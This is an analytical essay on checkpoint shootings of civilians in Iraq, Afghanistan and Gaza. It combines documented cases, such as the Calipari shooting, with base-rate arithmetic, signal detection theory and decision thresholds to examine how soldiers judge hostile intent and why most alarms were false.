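Some people had an innocent reason to hurry. On 30 May 2006, soldiers in Samarra fired on an approaching car and killed two women, one of whom was pregnant. Her brother, who was driving, told reporters he had been rushing her to a maternity hospital and had seen no warning. The military said he had ignored repeated signals in a marked prohibited area. No Iraqi witness gave a statement to the investigation, but it recommended checking whether signs told drivers when a road was for coalition forces only. In August 2003,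 soldiers in Baghdad shot two Iraqi policemen whose unmarked car was chasing criminals. A witness told the Human Rights Watch investigator that one of the policemen had got out with his hands raised, shouting that he was police.

In most of these cases the soldiers correctly described the car as going fast or passing the warning, but were wrong about why. A camera that measured the speed more exactly would not have shown whether the driver was an attacker, half blind or on his way to a hospital.

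### Shovels, descriptions and other people's gunfire

Soldiers also shot people who were not approaching them but appeared to be laying bombs. Just Security's *Hostile Intent and Civilian Protection* asks whether a man digging by a road at night is planting explosives or farming while it is cool. The crew of an armoured vehicle near Taji faced this question in October 2005, when they saw a crouching figure on a thermal sight at four in the morning. They looked for sheep or a house that might explain why he was there. When they moved closer, he picked something up and ran, and they killed him.

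The soldiers found a shovel under the body. A neighbour explained that the dead man was a farmer who opened his irrigation channels at night. He tested positive for weapon-making residue, so the file doesn't entirely rule out the soldiers' reading, but they found no bomb or trigger.

In March 2006 a sniper in western Baghdad killed a boy of 12 or 13 who had crouched beside a highway for about 45 seconds. The team believed he had buried a bomb, but there was none. One senior officer wrote that the sniper had acted as the officer expected. In another file, evidently on the same shooting, the officer in charge ordered retraining for every sniper in the brigade and withdrew the sniper's certification. The two officers had the same facts but disagreed about whether the boy's conduct justified the shot.

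A description of a wanted car could make an ordinary one look dangerous. In October 2005, soldiers in Kirkuk had orders to watch for a dark Opel carrying a bomb. A dark Opel appeared and did not slow down, and a soldier shot the driver, whose wife and children were with him.

Soldiers also took other soldiers' fire as evidence of a threat, so one soldier's mistake could lead others to fire. That same month, a patrol came round a corner and saw other friendly troops shooting at a slow-moving car. Its members thought they saw muzzle flashes from the car and joined in, killing three unarmed people. The investigating officer reasoned that if friendly forces were already firing, somebody must have identified an enemy.

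### When soldiers were right

The archive consists mostly of deaths that someone thought worth investigating, so it is a poor source of correct judgments, though it contains some. In April 2005 a patrol lying in wait at a known bomb site saw three men from a van carry a tyre with something inside it. The soldiers opened fire and later found two artillery rounds in the tyre. They had fired because of the place and the object, which were better evidence of hostile intent than nervousness or speed would have been.

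But even these signs could be ambiguous. In May 2005, at another spot where insurgents had planted bombs, soldiers fired 134 rounds at a car after two men propped a tyre against a rock. Both men died. The investigating officer decided they had shown hostile intent, but the ACLU's summary mentions no explosives.

The clearest success at a control point, which is not in the investigation files, came in March 2006, when a gunner near Fallujah stopped a car bomb. General Chiarelli told Stars and Stripes that "a whole bunch of people" would have died if the soldiers had not reacted as they did. He gave no details of the driving or the warnings, so we can't tell whether the bomber did anything that the harmless drivers in the files had not. The gunner may have applied the same test as the other gunners to a car that happened to contain a bomb.

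Chiarelli wanted soldiers to count the people in a car before firing, because few suicide car bombers, if any, carried passengers. That could have saved several of the families in the files if the gunner could see into the car, but often he couldn't. In March 2006, Marines fired on a van without knowing how many people were in it, killing three and wounding nine.

Failing to recognise a real attacker also affected what soldiers did next. On 29 March 2003, a suicide bomber near Najaf killed four American troops who had walked up to his car. Two days later, soldiers near the same city fired on a van full of women and children. PBS NewsHour's *Iraqi Civillian Casualties Result From Incidents At Checkpoints* (2003) gives two accounts of the shooting. The military said the driver had ignored warning shots and that seven people had died. A Washington Post reporter who was there counted ten dead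 and heard a captain scold his men for not firing the warning shots soon enough.

### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

Two governments investigated one checkpoint shooting in far more detail than the rest. On the evening of 4 March 2005, Nicola Calipari, a senior Italian intelligence officer, was taking the journalist Giuliana Sgrena to Baghdad airport, soon after securing her release from kidnappers. American soldiers fired on their car, killing him and wounding her and the driver, Andrea Carpani. American and Italian experts investigated the shooting together for over a month, but their governments could not agree and issued separate reports.

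Grillotalpa's blog post *Verbale Calipari* (2005) reproduces the American account of the shooting. The soldiers had parked two vehicles on a slip road to keep traffic off the airport road while an important visitor's convoy went by. They expected to stay about 15 minutes. The convoy had arrived by 8.20 p.m., but nobody told them because of a communications failure, and they were still there at 8.50. They had heard two car bomb alerts, one for a black car and one for a white car. They had used a spotlight and a green laser to turn back between 15 and 30 vehicles, many of which had stopped with screeching tyres.

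The soldiers had two marks on the road, the Alert Line and then the Warning Line, which was 83 metres from the gunner, Mario Lozano. Lozano saw the Italians' car about 140 metres away and shone the spotlight at it. When it reached the Warning Line, he fired a short burst into the grass, then dropped the light, swung the gun across and fired at the engine. Eleven bullets hit the car, which stopped no more than seven seconds after crossing the Alert Line.

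The Italian findings come from The Washington Times (2005), which quotes the Italian news agency ANSA, and from The New York Sun's *Italy Blames U.S. In Death of Agent*.

| | American inquiry | Italian inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 50 mph, faster than any other car that evening | 25 to 35 mph, by the driver's estimate |
| Warnings | Spotlight, laser, shouting and a warning burst | No warning signals |
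| The scene | Soldiers moved the vehicles to take the wounded to hospital and reopen the road | The removal of evidence made a full investigation harder |
| Explanation | A tragic accident; the gunner followed the rules | Stress, inexperience and fatigue; no sign of a deliberate killing |

The soldiers' and survivors' accounts of the warnings may conflict less than they seem to. At 50 mph, the car would have taken about two and a half seconds to travel from where Lozano first saw it to the Warning Line, and at 30 mph a little over four. According to CBS News, the survivors said they saw a light at virtually the same moment the shooting began. The soldiers could have given every warning they described, and the people in the car could still have noticed only a light and gunfire.

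The measurements in the American report fit the Italian account of the car's speed better than the American one. The car stopped about 45 metres beyond the Warning Line, and according to the report, Carpani braked only when bullets began to hit the car. A car going 50 mph needs roughly 38 metres to stop on a dry road once the driver brakes, and more on a wet road, as it was that night. To stop where he did from that speed, Carpani would have had to brake within a third of a second of the warning burst, before Lozano had time to swing the gun and hit the car. Unless one of the recorded positions is wrong, the car had probably slowed below 50 mph by then or had never been going that fast.

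Even 50 mph would not have been unusual there. When a radar operator measured traffic at the same spot three weeks later, on a dry road, cars crossed the Alert Line at an average of 44 to 46 mph and slowed to about 25 mph by the start of the bend.

An American sergeant who spoke with Carpani in Spanish after the shooting reported that Carpani gave a different account, saying he had heard shots from somewhere, panicked and sped up. That would make him another driver who fled from gunfire, but in the Italian report he was not in a hurry. Nobody has reconciled the two versions, and the conversation took place in a second language minutes after Carpani's colleague died.

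Both sides agreed that the scene had been disturbed. A commander had the car put back in place about two hours later, but nobody collected the spent cartridge cases, and the examiners who analysed the bullet holes in the car could not visit the site because it was too dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2005) pointed out that the soldiers had put out no warning signs or rubber speed bumps. American procedures required more preparation at a checkpoint than at a temporary roadblock like this one, though a driver would be unlikely to know the difference. The American report itself recommended that the military consider temporary speed bumps and clearer signs, and that it reassess having the gunner work both the spotlight and the gun.

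The US military disciplined no one. Italian prosecutors charged Lozano with murder, and a court in Rome began trying him in his absence in 2007, but ruled that October that Italy had no jurisdiction. Italy's highest court rejected the lower court's reasoning in 2008 but left the case closed, so no court decided which account of the seven seconds was right.

### Two shootings in Gaza

Two Israeli inquiries describe some of the same errors almost 20 years later. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in the Shejaiya district of Gaza City killed three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samer Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had escaped their captors. According to the military's findings, published on 28 December, the men had taken off their shirts, and one was carrying a white flag. A soldier with a limited view judged them a threat and fired, killing two. The third fled. About 15 minutes later the battalion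 commander heard him calling for help, ordered the troops to hold their fire and told him to come out. Two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank shot him.

In this case the soldiers misread signals from people trying to show they were harmless, whereas at the Iraqi checkpoints drivers misread the soldiers' signals. Five days before the shooting, troops heard cries for help in Hebrew from a building and took them for a Hamas trick. The day before the shooting, a drone filmed signs on a building asking for help for three hostages, and the troops suspected a trap. Once soldiers expect a ruse, a white flag or a call in their own language can make them more suspicious, and people have few ways left to prove they are harmless.

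Herzi Halevi, the chief of the general staff, said that the deaths could have been prevented and that the soldiers had acted without malice. Troops learned who the three men were only when they checked the bodies. The first report, that a soldier had shot three terrorists, might never have been corrected if the men had been Palestinians.

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli troops near Rafah killed 15 people: eight Palestinian Red Crescent medics, six civil defence workers and a United Nations employee. The military said that vehicles had approached suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. The New York Times then published a video from a dead medic's phone that showed marked ambulances and a fire engine with their headlights and flashing lights on, followed by several minutes of gunfire. The military acknowledged that its first account had been mistaken.

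According to the military's inquiry, published on 20 April, soldiers had already fired that night on an ambulance they mistook for a Hamas vehicle. When the convoy came to look for the missing crew, the officer in charge thought more Hamas fighters were arriving and ordered his men to fire. The military blamed poor visibility at night and called this an operational misunderstanding, but it classed the later shooting at a United Nations vehicle as a breach of orders.

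As in the Iraqi files, an earlier alarm affected how soldiers interpreted what they saw next, and people with good reason to hurry looked like attackers. But poor visibility can't explain why the first official account said that the vehicles' lights were off. The inquiry found that the deputy battalion commander had given an incomplete and inaccurate report, and the military dismissed him. Soldiers had also crushed the vehicles and buried them near the bodies, which the inquiry called a mistake but not an attempt at concealment.

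The military also said that six of the dead had been Hamas members but published no evidence, and the Red Crescent rejected the inquiry's findings. Even if the claim were true, the military established it only after the shooting, so it could not have been why the soldiers fired.

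## Why rare attackers make most alarms false

Attackers were so rare among the people who passed soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan that even an excellent judge of intent would have been wrong about most of the people he suspected. The same arithmetic applies to a computer program.

Suppose that 1 vehicle in 100,000 carries a bomb. A judge flags 99% of the bombers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless vehicles. (All three numbers are illustrative.) If 10 million vehicles pass:

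- 100 carry bombs, and the judge flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the judge flags 1% of them, which is 99,999.

The judge flags 100,098 vehicles in total. About 1 in 1,000 of them (99) carry bombs, and the rest are false alarms.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule, after the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes:

P(attack | flag) = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

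The left side is the probability that a vehicle the judge flags is attacking. b is the base rate, h is the share of attackers the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless vehicles the judge flags.

People who hear that a judge catches 99% of bombers (h = 99%) easily assume that a flagged vehicle has a 99% chance of carrying a bomb, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. Catching more bombers would hardly change the real chance. Even if the judge caught all 100 bombers, only about 1 flagged vehicle in 1,000 would carry a bomb. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless vehicle in 10,000, about 1 flagged vehicle in 11 would carry a bomb.

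### How rare car bombers were in Iraq

The real base rate can only be estimated roughly without a count of passing vehicles. The US military counted 411 suicide car bombings in Iraq in 2005, according to NZ Herald's *Iraq insurgency attacks soar* (2006). Brookings (2005), an American research institute, put the number of registered cars in Iraq at 3.1 million in October 2005. That makes about one bombing in 2005 for every 7,500 registered cars.

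But a suicide bomber attacks once, while a harmless car may pass soldiers many times. The base rate per encounter therefore depends on how often an ordinary car met soldiers. The table shows several guesses for that number, with the same judge, who catches 99% of bombers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless vehicles.

| How often each car met soldiers | Encounters with a bomber | Flagged vehicles that carry a bomb |
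|---|---|---|
| Once in the year | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 77 |
| Once a month | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 900 |
| Once a week | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Once a day | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 28,000 |

The illustrative figure of 1 in 100,000 is close to the monthly row. Baghdad's traffic suggests that the truth may have been lower. IWPR, a non-profit news organisation, put the number of official checkpoints in the city at around 1,000. In Stars and Stripes' *Fighting the insurgents one car at a time*, a few hundred vehicles pass through one Baghdad checkpoint during an operation. If every checkpoint saw 300 vehicles a day, the city would have had about 110 million encounters a year. Even if all 411 bombings had happened there, only 1 encounter in 270,000 would have involved a bomber. (The number of checkpoints is from after the 2005 elections and may be too high for that year.)

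The other inputs are uncertain too, but they matter less. CEIC's *Iraq Registered Motor Vehicles*, a commercial data page, gives 2.175 million vehicles for 2005, which would raise the base rate by about 40%. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq at a glance* lists 873 car bombs of all kinds that year, including those set off with no attacker inside. Counting all of them would roughly double the base rate.

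The danger also varied widely by province. Brookings reported that 85% of insurgent attacks occurred in four of Iraq's 18 provinces, which held less than 42% of the population. If car bombings followed the same pattern, a soldier in those provinces faced at least twice the national base rate. That is good reason for more care there, but it only raises the monthly figure from 1 in 90,000 to about 1 in 45,000.

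Soldiers would have found it hard to learn any of this from experience. At 1 encounter in 270,000, a checkpoint that saw 300 vehicles a day would meet a bomber about once in two and a half years, so most gunners would go home without having seen one. They did hear about the explosions, which tripled in number between 2004 and 2005. They were less likely to think about the traffic, which Brookings estimated was two and a half times as heavy in January 2005 as a year earlier. So the share of bombers among passing cars probably rose much less than soldiers would have guessed from the news.

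### Ability and threshold

A judge can reduce false alarms by getting better at telling bombers from harmless drivers, or just by demanding more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly to study radar operators, distinguishes between these two methods.

In the theory, every vehicle arouses some amount of suspicion in the judge. Bombers arouse more on average than harmless drivers, but the groups overlap because some harmless drivers speed and some bombers drive normally. The judge's ability is the distance between the groups. The threshold is the amount of suspicion at which the judge acts. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses, and lowering it does the reverse, but neither makes the judge better at telling the groups apart.

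The judge in the first example can show how steep this trade is. Assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. To catch 99% of bombers while flagging 1% of harmless vehicles, the judge needs the two averages to lie 4.65 standard deviations apart. Keeping that ability fixed and moving only the threshold gives these results for the same 10 million vehicles and 100 bombers:

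| Harmless vehicles flagged | Bombers missed | Flagged vehicles that carry a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 35 | 39% |

The last row has a thousandth as many false alarms as the first, but a third of the bombers get through. Results in real traffic would probably be worse, because extreme cases are more common on roads than in a bell curve. The half-blind man who drove past a queue at 60 mph was harmless but looked about as dangerous as a driver can. Only a threshold so high that soldiers hardly ever fired would have saved him.

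Whether protecting civilians endangers troops depends on how it is done. If soldiers are told to wait for more evidence and nothing else changes, they will miss more attackers, so the soldiers who complained about narrow rules had a point. But a longer view of the road or a row of speed bumps can make harmless drivers easier to recognise, which can reduce both missed attackers and false alarms. The Joint Staff's finding that protecting civilians did no apparent harm to troops is easier to believe of measures like these than of orders to hold fire.

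Thresholds can also move without anyone giving an order. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, people missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when fewer than 1 bag in 100 did. People who rarely find a target become less willing to report one. A guard who has waved through thousands of harmless cars might likewise become less willing to judge a car hostile. But unlike the searchers, he could die if he misses an attacker, and a friend's death the week before may lower his threshold again.

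### When firing costs fewer lives than waiting

To choose a threshold, someone has to compare the two errors. Let p be the probability that the car is attacking. Let L_F be the loss from shooting a harmless person or family, and L_M the loss from a miss. If the soldier fires, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_F. If he holds fire, it is p × L_M. Firing has the smaller expected loss when p × L_M is greater than (1 − p) × L_F, which rearranges to:

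p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

Suppose the car holds two people and a bomb would kill eight. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%. At that probability, on average, firing kills 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 harmless people, and waiting results in 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 deaths.

A soldier who followed this rule perfectly would still be wrong in four out of five borderline cases. A large number of innocent deaths therefore doesn't prove on its own that soldiers judged badly. Whether they did depends on how that number compares with the number of real attackers they stopped.

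The same threshold applies to software. Where 1 vehicle in 100,000 carries a bomber, a program's warning could justify shooting only if it raised the probability of an attack to 1 in 5. Even a program that caught 99% of bombers would meet that standard only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 1 harmless vehicle in 25,000. A program advertised as 99% accurate would fall far short.

Less drastic actions need much less evidence. If delaying a car's occupants to search it is a thousandth as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold for a search is about 0.1%. Flags from the judge in the first example are right about once in 1,000 times, which just about meets that threshold. They may therefore justify searching the boot, though they come nowhere near justifying shooting.

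We can estimate L_M from real attacks. Iraq Body Count's *Casualties of suicide bombings in Iraq, 2003-2010* (2011) reports that 79 suicide bombings killed 200 coalition soldiers, or about 2.5 per bombing. It also counts at least 1,003 suicide bombings with civilian casualties, which killed 12,284 civilians, or about 12 per bombing. With two people in the suspect car, the threshold is 44% if only soldiers are at risk and 14% if the bomb would reach a crowd. Both averages include bombers on foot and leave out attacks that hurt nobody in the group being counted, so they probably overstate the loss from a typical miss.

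The formula also assumes that shooting a bomber saves everyone. If his bomb still does its full harm half the time, shooting him saves an average of four lives instead of eight, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Mistaken shootings can also lead to later deaths. General Chiarelli believed that every one recruited new attackers, and the Christian Science Monitor's *A speeding sedan and a close call for one marine unit* notes that such shootings helped the bombers by turning Iraqis against the troops. If each mistaken shooting led to one extra death later, L_F would be 3 and the threshold would rise from 20% to 27%.

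### Whether a soldier's life counts for more

So far every life has counted the same. If a soldier's life counts three times as much as a civilian's, L_M becomes 24 and the threshold falls to about 8%. If a civilian's life counts twice as much as a soldier's, L_F becomes 4 and the threshold rises to 33%.

Those who would give soldiers more weight argue that a state has special duties to the people it sends into danger, and that nobody has to let himself be killed because a stranger might be harmless. A dead guard also can't protect anyone else. The case for giving civilians more weight is that soldiers have armour, weapons and training. Soldiers also chose where to put the checkpoint and, unless conscripted, accepted the risk when they joined, while the family in the car made no such choices. Many people also think that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death,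 which would raise the threshold for shooting even if every life counted equally.

Neither these arguments nor the American rules of engagement specify a number. But a modest disagreement about weights makes little difference. Tripling the value of soldiers' lives still leaves a threshold of 8%, many times the base rate in any row of the table above.

The person holding the gun may use very different weights. In the Los Angeles Times article *Shots to the Heart of Iraq*, a security contractor who had seen a colleague die in a suicide bombing said, "I'd rather be tried by 12 than carried by six." A trial was unlikely. Brigadier General Don Alston, the spokesman for the US-led force, told the newspaper that he knew of no soldier the military had disciplined for shooting a civilian at a checkpoint. Someone who regards his own death as 50 times worse than killing a stranger would fire when the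 probability of an attack reached about 2%. That might be understandable in a frightened man, but a machine would have no life of its own to protect, and an army that programmed the same weights into it would be choosing them deliberately.

### Counting heads

A soldier can move from the base rate towards a useful probability by looking for signs. The value of a sign depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more often it appears among attackers than among harmless people. Bayes' rule is simplest in this form:

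odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

Chiarelli's advice to count the people in each car, which assumed that suicide car bombers drive alone, shows why most alarms are false when attackers are rare. He gave no percentages, but suppose for illustration that 98% of bombers drive alone and that 40% of harmless cars hold only a driver.

A lone driver then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.40, or about 2.5. That is weak evidence of an attack, because so many ordinary people drive alone. A car with passengers has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.60, or 1/30, which is strong evidence that it is harmless.

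A gunner might think, from a car's speed and direction, that there is a 20% chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. Seeing a lone driver would raise the odds to about 0.6 to 1, a probability of 38%, while seeing passengers would lower them to 1 to 120, or less than 1%. If the threshold for firing is a 20% chance of an attack, he would be justified in firing after seeing passengers only if he had been about 88% sure of an attack before he noticed them.

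So the head count is mainly a reason to hold fire. Soldiers would be misusing it if they treated a lone driver as a suspect, because being alone only raises the probability that a driver is an attacker from a base rate of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 41,000. Chiarelli admitted to Stars and Stripes that the advice was easy for him to give from a palace. If a gunner counts one head because the children are lying on the floor, the rule makes him more confident that a harmless driver is an attacker.

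A description of a wanted car can be of little use because it fits many other cars. Private Jorel Abreu, a gunner, told Stars and Stripes that his unit once had orders to look for a green Opel and saw about 30 within ten minutes. Even if the wanted car was one of those 30, each had only about a 3% chance of being it. That would justify searching all of them, but not shooting a driver for failing to slow down, unless something else made an attack much more likely.

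### Attackers who learn the rule

A likelihood ratio describes how attackers have behaved so far, and attackers can change their behaviour once they know which signs soldiers rely on. In March 2007, according to the US military, insurgents drove up to a Baghdad checkpoint with two children in the back seat. Soldiers stopped the car but let it through. The adults parked near a market, ran away, and detonated the bomb, killing the children and three bystanders. "Children in the back seat lower suspicion," said Major General Michael Barbero, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Bombers are said to use young decoys*.

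These bombers weren't suicidal, so Chiarelli's observation about suicide bombers remained true. But a guard can't see whether a driver means to die, so he could no longer rely on passengers as a sign that a car was safe. If attackers carried passengers in 20% of cases instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio for passengers would rise from 1/30 to 1/3. The gunner who began at 20% would be at about 8% after seeing passengers, instead of below 1%. If attackers carried passengers as often as everyone else, seeing them wouldn't change his estimate at all.

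Barbero's case is a single incident, and military officials had few details to offer, so it doesn't show how common the tactic became. It may have stayed rare, since a bomber can easily drive slowly, but most groups find it harder to find passengers whom he is willing to kill or who are willing to die. Signs that are hard to fake should stay useful for longer, but a rule that relies on this one gives attackers a motive to put children in their cars.

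Other known habits of the soldiers had similar results. Tucker reported in *Iraqi women volunteer for checkpoint duties*, a US military news article, that insurgents dressed as women because soldiers were reluctant to search women, and recruited more women as bombers. The response in the town of Balad was to recruit Iraqi women to do the searches. This fixed the weakness without requiring anyone to judge intent better from a distance, which is probably why it was a good idea.

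Authorities in Baghdad tried a broader profile when they banned people from buying cars made before 2000, fearing that suicide bombers favoured older cars, according to IWPR's *Baghdad Traffic at a Standstill*. Even if bombers did, a city with over a million vehicles must have had a great many harmless old cars, so a car's age could have had only a small likelihood ratio. A bomber could also get round the ban by stealing a car or buying a newer one.

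Software that learned from past attacks would have the same problem, perhaps on a larger scale. If every checkpoint used one program, attackers who found a way past it could use the same method everywhere, whereas different guards make different mistakes. Developers could retrain the program, but with attacks this rare they might have only a few examples of the new tactic. Random searches avoid the problem because there is no sign to imitate, but they catch bombers only in proportion to the share of cars searched. Searching 24 out of 300 cars at random would find about 8% of bombers.

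### The records in this light

In Iraq, soldiers were far more selective than the judge who flags 1 harmless vehicle in 100. If each of the 3.1 million cars met soldiers once a month, the roughly 4,000 escalation-of-force incidents of 2005 mean that soldiers challenged a vehicle in only about 1 encounter in 9,000. Reuters' intelligence source said that at most 2% of those incidents involved a real threat. If the true share was close to 2%, and those threats were mostly car bombers, a challenged vehicle was about 1,800 times more likely to be dangerous than the average car. The soldiers could therefore have been quite good at picking out suspicious cars and still have been wrong 49 times out of 50.

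The share of attackers among the dead was higher. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 681 civilians and 120 insurgents, so insurgents were 15% of those two groups. Some increase would be expected, because many harmless drivers stopped before soldiers began shooting to kill. But the unit that fired often decided who had been an insurgent, which probably pushes the figure up. Counting people instead of vehicles pushes it down, because a family car can add five civilians while a lone bomber adds one insurgent. A true figure of 15% would fit a threshold a little below 20%, or a much lower one if some attackers were very obvious.

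Afghanistan looks worse, since Oppel reported that none of the 110 people whom troops killed or wounded had proved to be a threat. The true share of attackers could still have been above zero, because a small share could produce none in 110 by luck. By the rule of three, if none of n independent cases has some property, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. (Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.) For 110 people, the limit is about 2.7%.

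By the same rule, testers would have to run a program on about 75,000 harmless vehicles without a false alarm to establish that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 25,000.

However, the 110 people are not independent cases. Soldiers who fire at a car carrying five relatives make one judgment, and if one passenger is harmless, the others probably are too. It is better to count the 95 shootings, which raises the limit to about 3.2%. If only 50 of those shootings hurt anyone, the limit for those 50 would be 6%. The limit would rise further if one nervous unit carried out several of the shootings on the same road.

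Even 6% is well below the 20% threshold. If each of the 95 shootings had a 20% chance of involving an attacker, and the shootings were independent, the odds of finding none would have been less than one in a billion. Missing records could explain part of the gap, if units filed the bombers they stopped under another heading. Otherwise, either the soldiers greatly overestimated the danger, or they acted as though failing to stop an attacker was at least 15 times as bad as shooting a harmless person (about 30 times, using the 3.2% limit). If they overestimated the danger, soldiers would need better information about the cars. If they put that much weight on stopping attackers, commanders would need to decide how much risk their soldiers should accept.

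## Whether warnings separate attackers from harmless drivers

Warnings give harmless drivers a chance to stop or turn back, and give soldiers some evidence about anyone who keeps coming. Philip Root of DARPA told Defense One that he preferred to think about the first purpose, getting people who posed no threat out of the way. That also helps with the second, because when harmless drivers turn back, attackers make up a larger share of those who keep coming. Soldiers therefore have more reason to suspect a driver who has passed a stop sign than one who hasn't reached it yet.

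*The Threat Assessment Process (TAP)* (Bagwell, 2008) describes how American soldiers came to use warnings as a test of hostility, from the viewpoint of an Army lawyer who had served at the coalition's headquarters in Iraq. In the peacekeeping missions of the 1990s, soldiers first decided that someone was hostile and then escalated from shouting to shooting, to avoid using more force than they needed. That made sense with a stone-throwing crowd, but in Iraq soldiers struggled to tell who was hostile, and in 2005 commanders began telling them to use the same steps to find out.

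Instructors still taught soldiers to wait for signs of hostile intent before starting the steps, even though the rules told them to use the steps to find out whether there was hostile intent. A soldier who has already decided that a driver is dangerous before warning him may treat anything the driver does next as confirmation. Bagwell wanted soldiers to start the steps as soon as an approaching car made them even slightly suspicious, because waving a flag hurts nobody. He also wanted to drop the word "escalation", because it led soldiers to think that each step had to fail before they could try the next.

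### Three ignored warnings

Suppose that 95% of bombers ignore a warning, and that 5% of harmless drivers also ignore it because they don't notice or understand it. (Both numbers are illustrative.) Ignoring the warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. If 1 vehicle in 100,000 carries a bomb, the odds after a driver ignores three warnings are:

(1 / 99,999) × 19 × 19 × 19 ≈ 0.069

That is a probability of about 6%, still well below the 20% threshold for firing in the earlier example. A fourth ignored warning would raise the probability to 57%.

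Multiplying by 19 each time is correct only if the warnings are independent, so that a harmless driver who misses one is no more likely than anyone else to miss the next. On a real road he usually is more likely to. If he missed a flag because it was dark or his eyesight was poor, he will probably miss a hand signal too. Suppose that 63% of the harmless drivers who miss the first warning also miss the second, and 63% of those miss the third. The second and third warnings then have likelihood ratios of only 0.95 / 0.63, or about 1.5. For 10 million vehicles, 100 of them with bombs, the results are:

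| | Harmless drivers who ignore all three | Bombers who ignore all three | Chance that such a driver is a bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warnings | 1,250 | 86 | 6% |
| One cause behind all three | About 200,000 | 86 | 0.04% |

In both cases the gunner sees a car that has ignored three warnings, but the probability of a bomb differs by a factor of about 150. Root's remark that a driver eventually fails too many tests is therefore incomplete, because it also matters how much the tests differ. The man who drove past the Marines in May 2006 did not stop for flags, a flare or a tracer round, but his poor eyesight may explain all three failures. A loudspeaker or a row of speed bumps would have been a better second test than another visual signal.

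The calculation also assumes that bombers ignore warnings, and nobody has published figures on how often they do. A bomber may obey to get closer, and the bomber near Najaf in 2003 killed soldiers who had walked up to his car. If half of all bombers obeyed each warning, the likelihood ratio for ignoring one would fall from 19 to 10, and a driver who ignored three independent warnings would have only a 1% probability of being a bomber. Stopping would also be weak evidence that a driver was harmless. Still, a sign that makes a bomber stop 100 metres away protects the soldiers even if they don't know he is a bomber.

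### Shouts, signs and gunfire

Magnuson reported in *Lasers seen as solution to checkpoint safety* that soldiers often had few ways to warn drivers except to scream and wave their arms. The science chief of the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons directorate was getting calls every week from senior officers who wanted something better.

General Chiarelli complained to Stars and Stripes that most of his young soldiers could not speak Arabic, so their shouts were of little use. A chapter of *War and Occupation in Iraq* by Global Policy Forum, an advocacy group that opposed the occupation, describes the same problem among British troops in Basra. At about 8.30 one evening in August 2003, Walid Fayay Mazban was driving his family through dark streets with no electricity. Soldiers at a temporary checkpoint shouted "stop" in English. Mazban did not understand English and may not have heard them. He drove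 through, and they shot him from behind.

If neither a bomber nor a harmless driver would stop at such a shout, driving on has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the probability of an attack. Bagwell thought that soldiers had often mistaken civilians for threats because the soldiers had not told them clearly what to do, and he wrote that a soldier needs to know that the driver noticed the warning and chose to ignore it. But he also wrote that failing to get a driver's attention gives the soldier important information. That is true only if it is harder to get a bomber's attention than another driver's, and he offered no evidence that it is.

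Hand signals can mean different things to the two sides, as when soldiers near Mahmudiyah waved a light that a driver might have taken as an invitation to proceed. Signs in the local language are clearer and take none of the gunner's time, but they are harder to use in a convoy. Many American vehicles carried signs telling drivers to stay 100 metres back, which Bagwell called unrealistic in Baghdad's heavy traffic. The signs also didn't warn drivers approaching from the front or side. In June 2005 a visitor to Baghdad, Salah Jmor, did not see an American convoy joining the motorway he was on, and a single bullet hit him in the head. According to Global Policy Forum, his brother said there had been no warning or signal to slow down.

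A flare is visible from further away, but a gunner has to get hold of one first, and a driver who sees it may not know it is meant for him. The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study found that pen flares and laser dazzlers (lasers that dazzle a driver without permanently harming his eyes) had sometimes calmed situations and made deadly force unnecessary. It gave no figures and said troops did not always have these tools or use them.

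Most drivers notice a warning shot if they are close enough, but warning shots are dangerous. Soldiers in Iraq reported hundreds of civilians injured by ricochets. Human rights groups warned that drivers sometimes took the shots for an enemy attack and sped up to escape. Soldiers treat speeding up as proof of hostile intent, so a warning shot can make a harmless driver look like a bomber. A spokesman for an American military police brigade told Stars and Stripes that soldiers were using warning shots "way too often", frequently against people who were just driving badly.

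Shots at the engine or tyres are meant to stop a car without killing anyone. If they succeed, soldiers no longer have to judge the driver's intent in a hurry. Chiarelli said such shots could be inaccurate. Brookings' *Troops Need Not Shoot in Afghanistan*, a commentary on non-lethal weapons, adds that a soldier with little time usually finds the driver an easier target, and that automatic fire at a moving car often hits the passengers too.

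### Lights and lasers on test tracks

*Tactical Checkpoint* (Mezzacappa, Sheridan and colleagues, 2010) describes four daylight experiments in which an Army laboratory in New Jersey tested some of these devices with 30 drivers on a track. In one, the researchers shone a green laser for 1.4 seconds, or a red, green or white light for one second, without telling the drivers what it meant. Nobody stopped, and most drivers simply carried on, whatever the colour.

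The drivers had been told to drive straight down the middle of the track, which gave them a reason to continue, and none of them feared being shot. Even so, the result suggests that an unexplained light is a very poor test. If none of 30 drivers stops, probably at least 90% of harmless drivers would ignore the light. Even if every bomber ignored it too, the likelihood ratio would be at most about 1.1.

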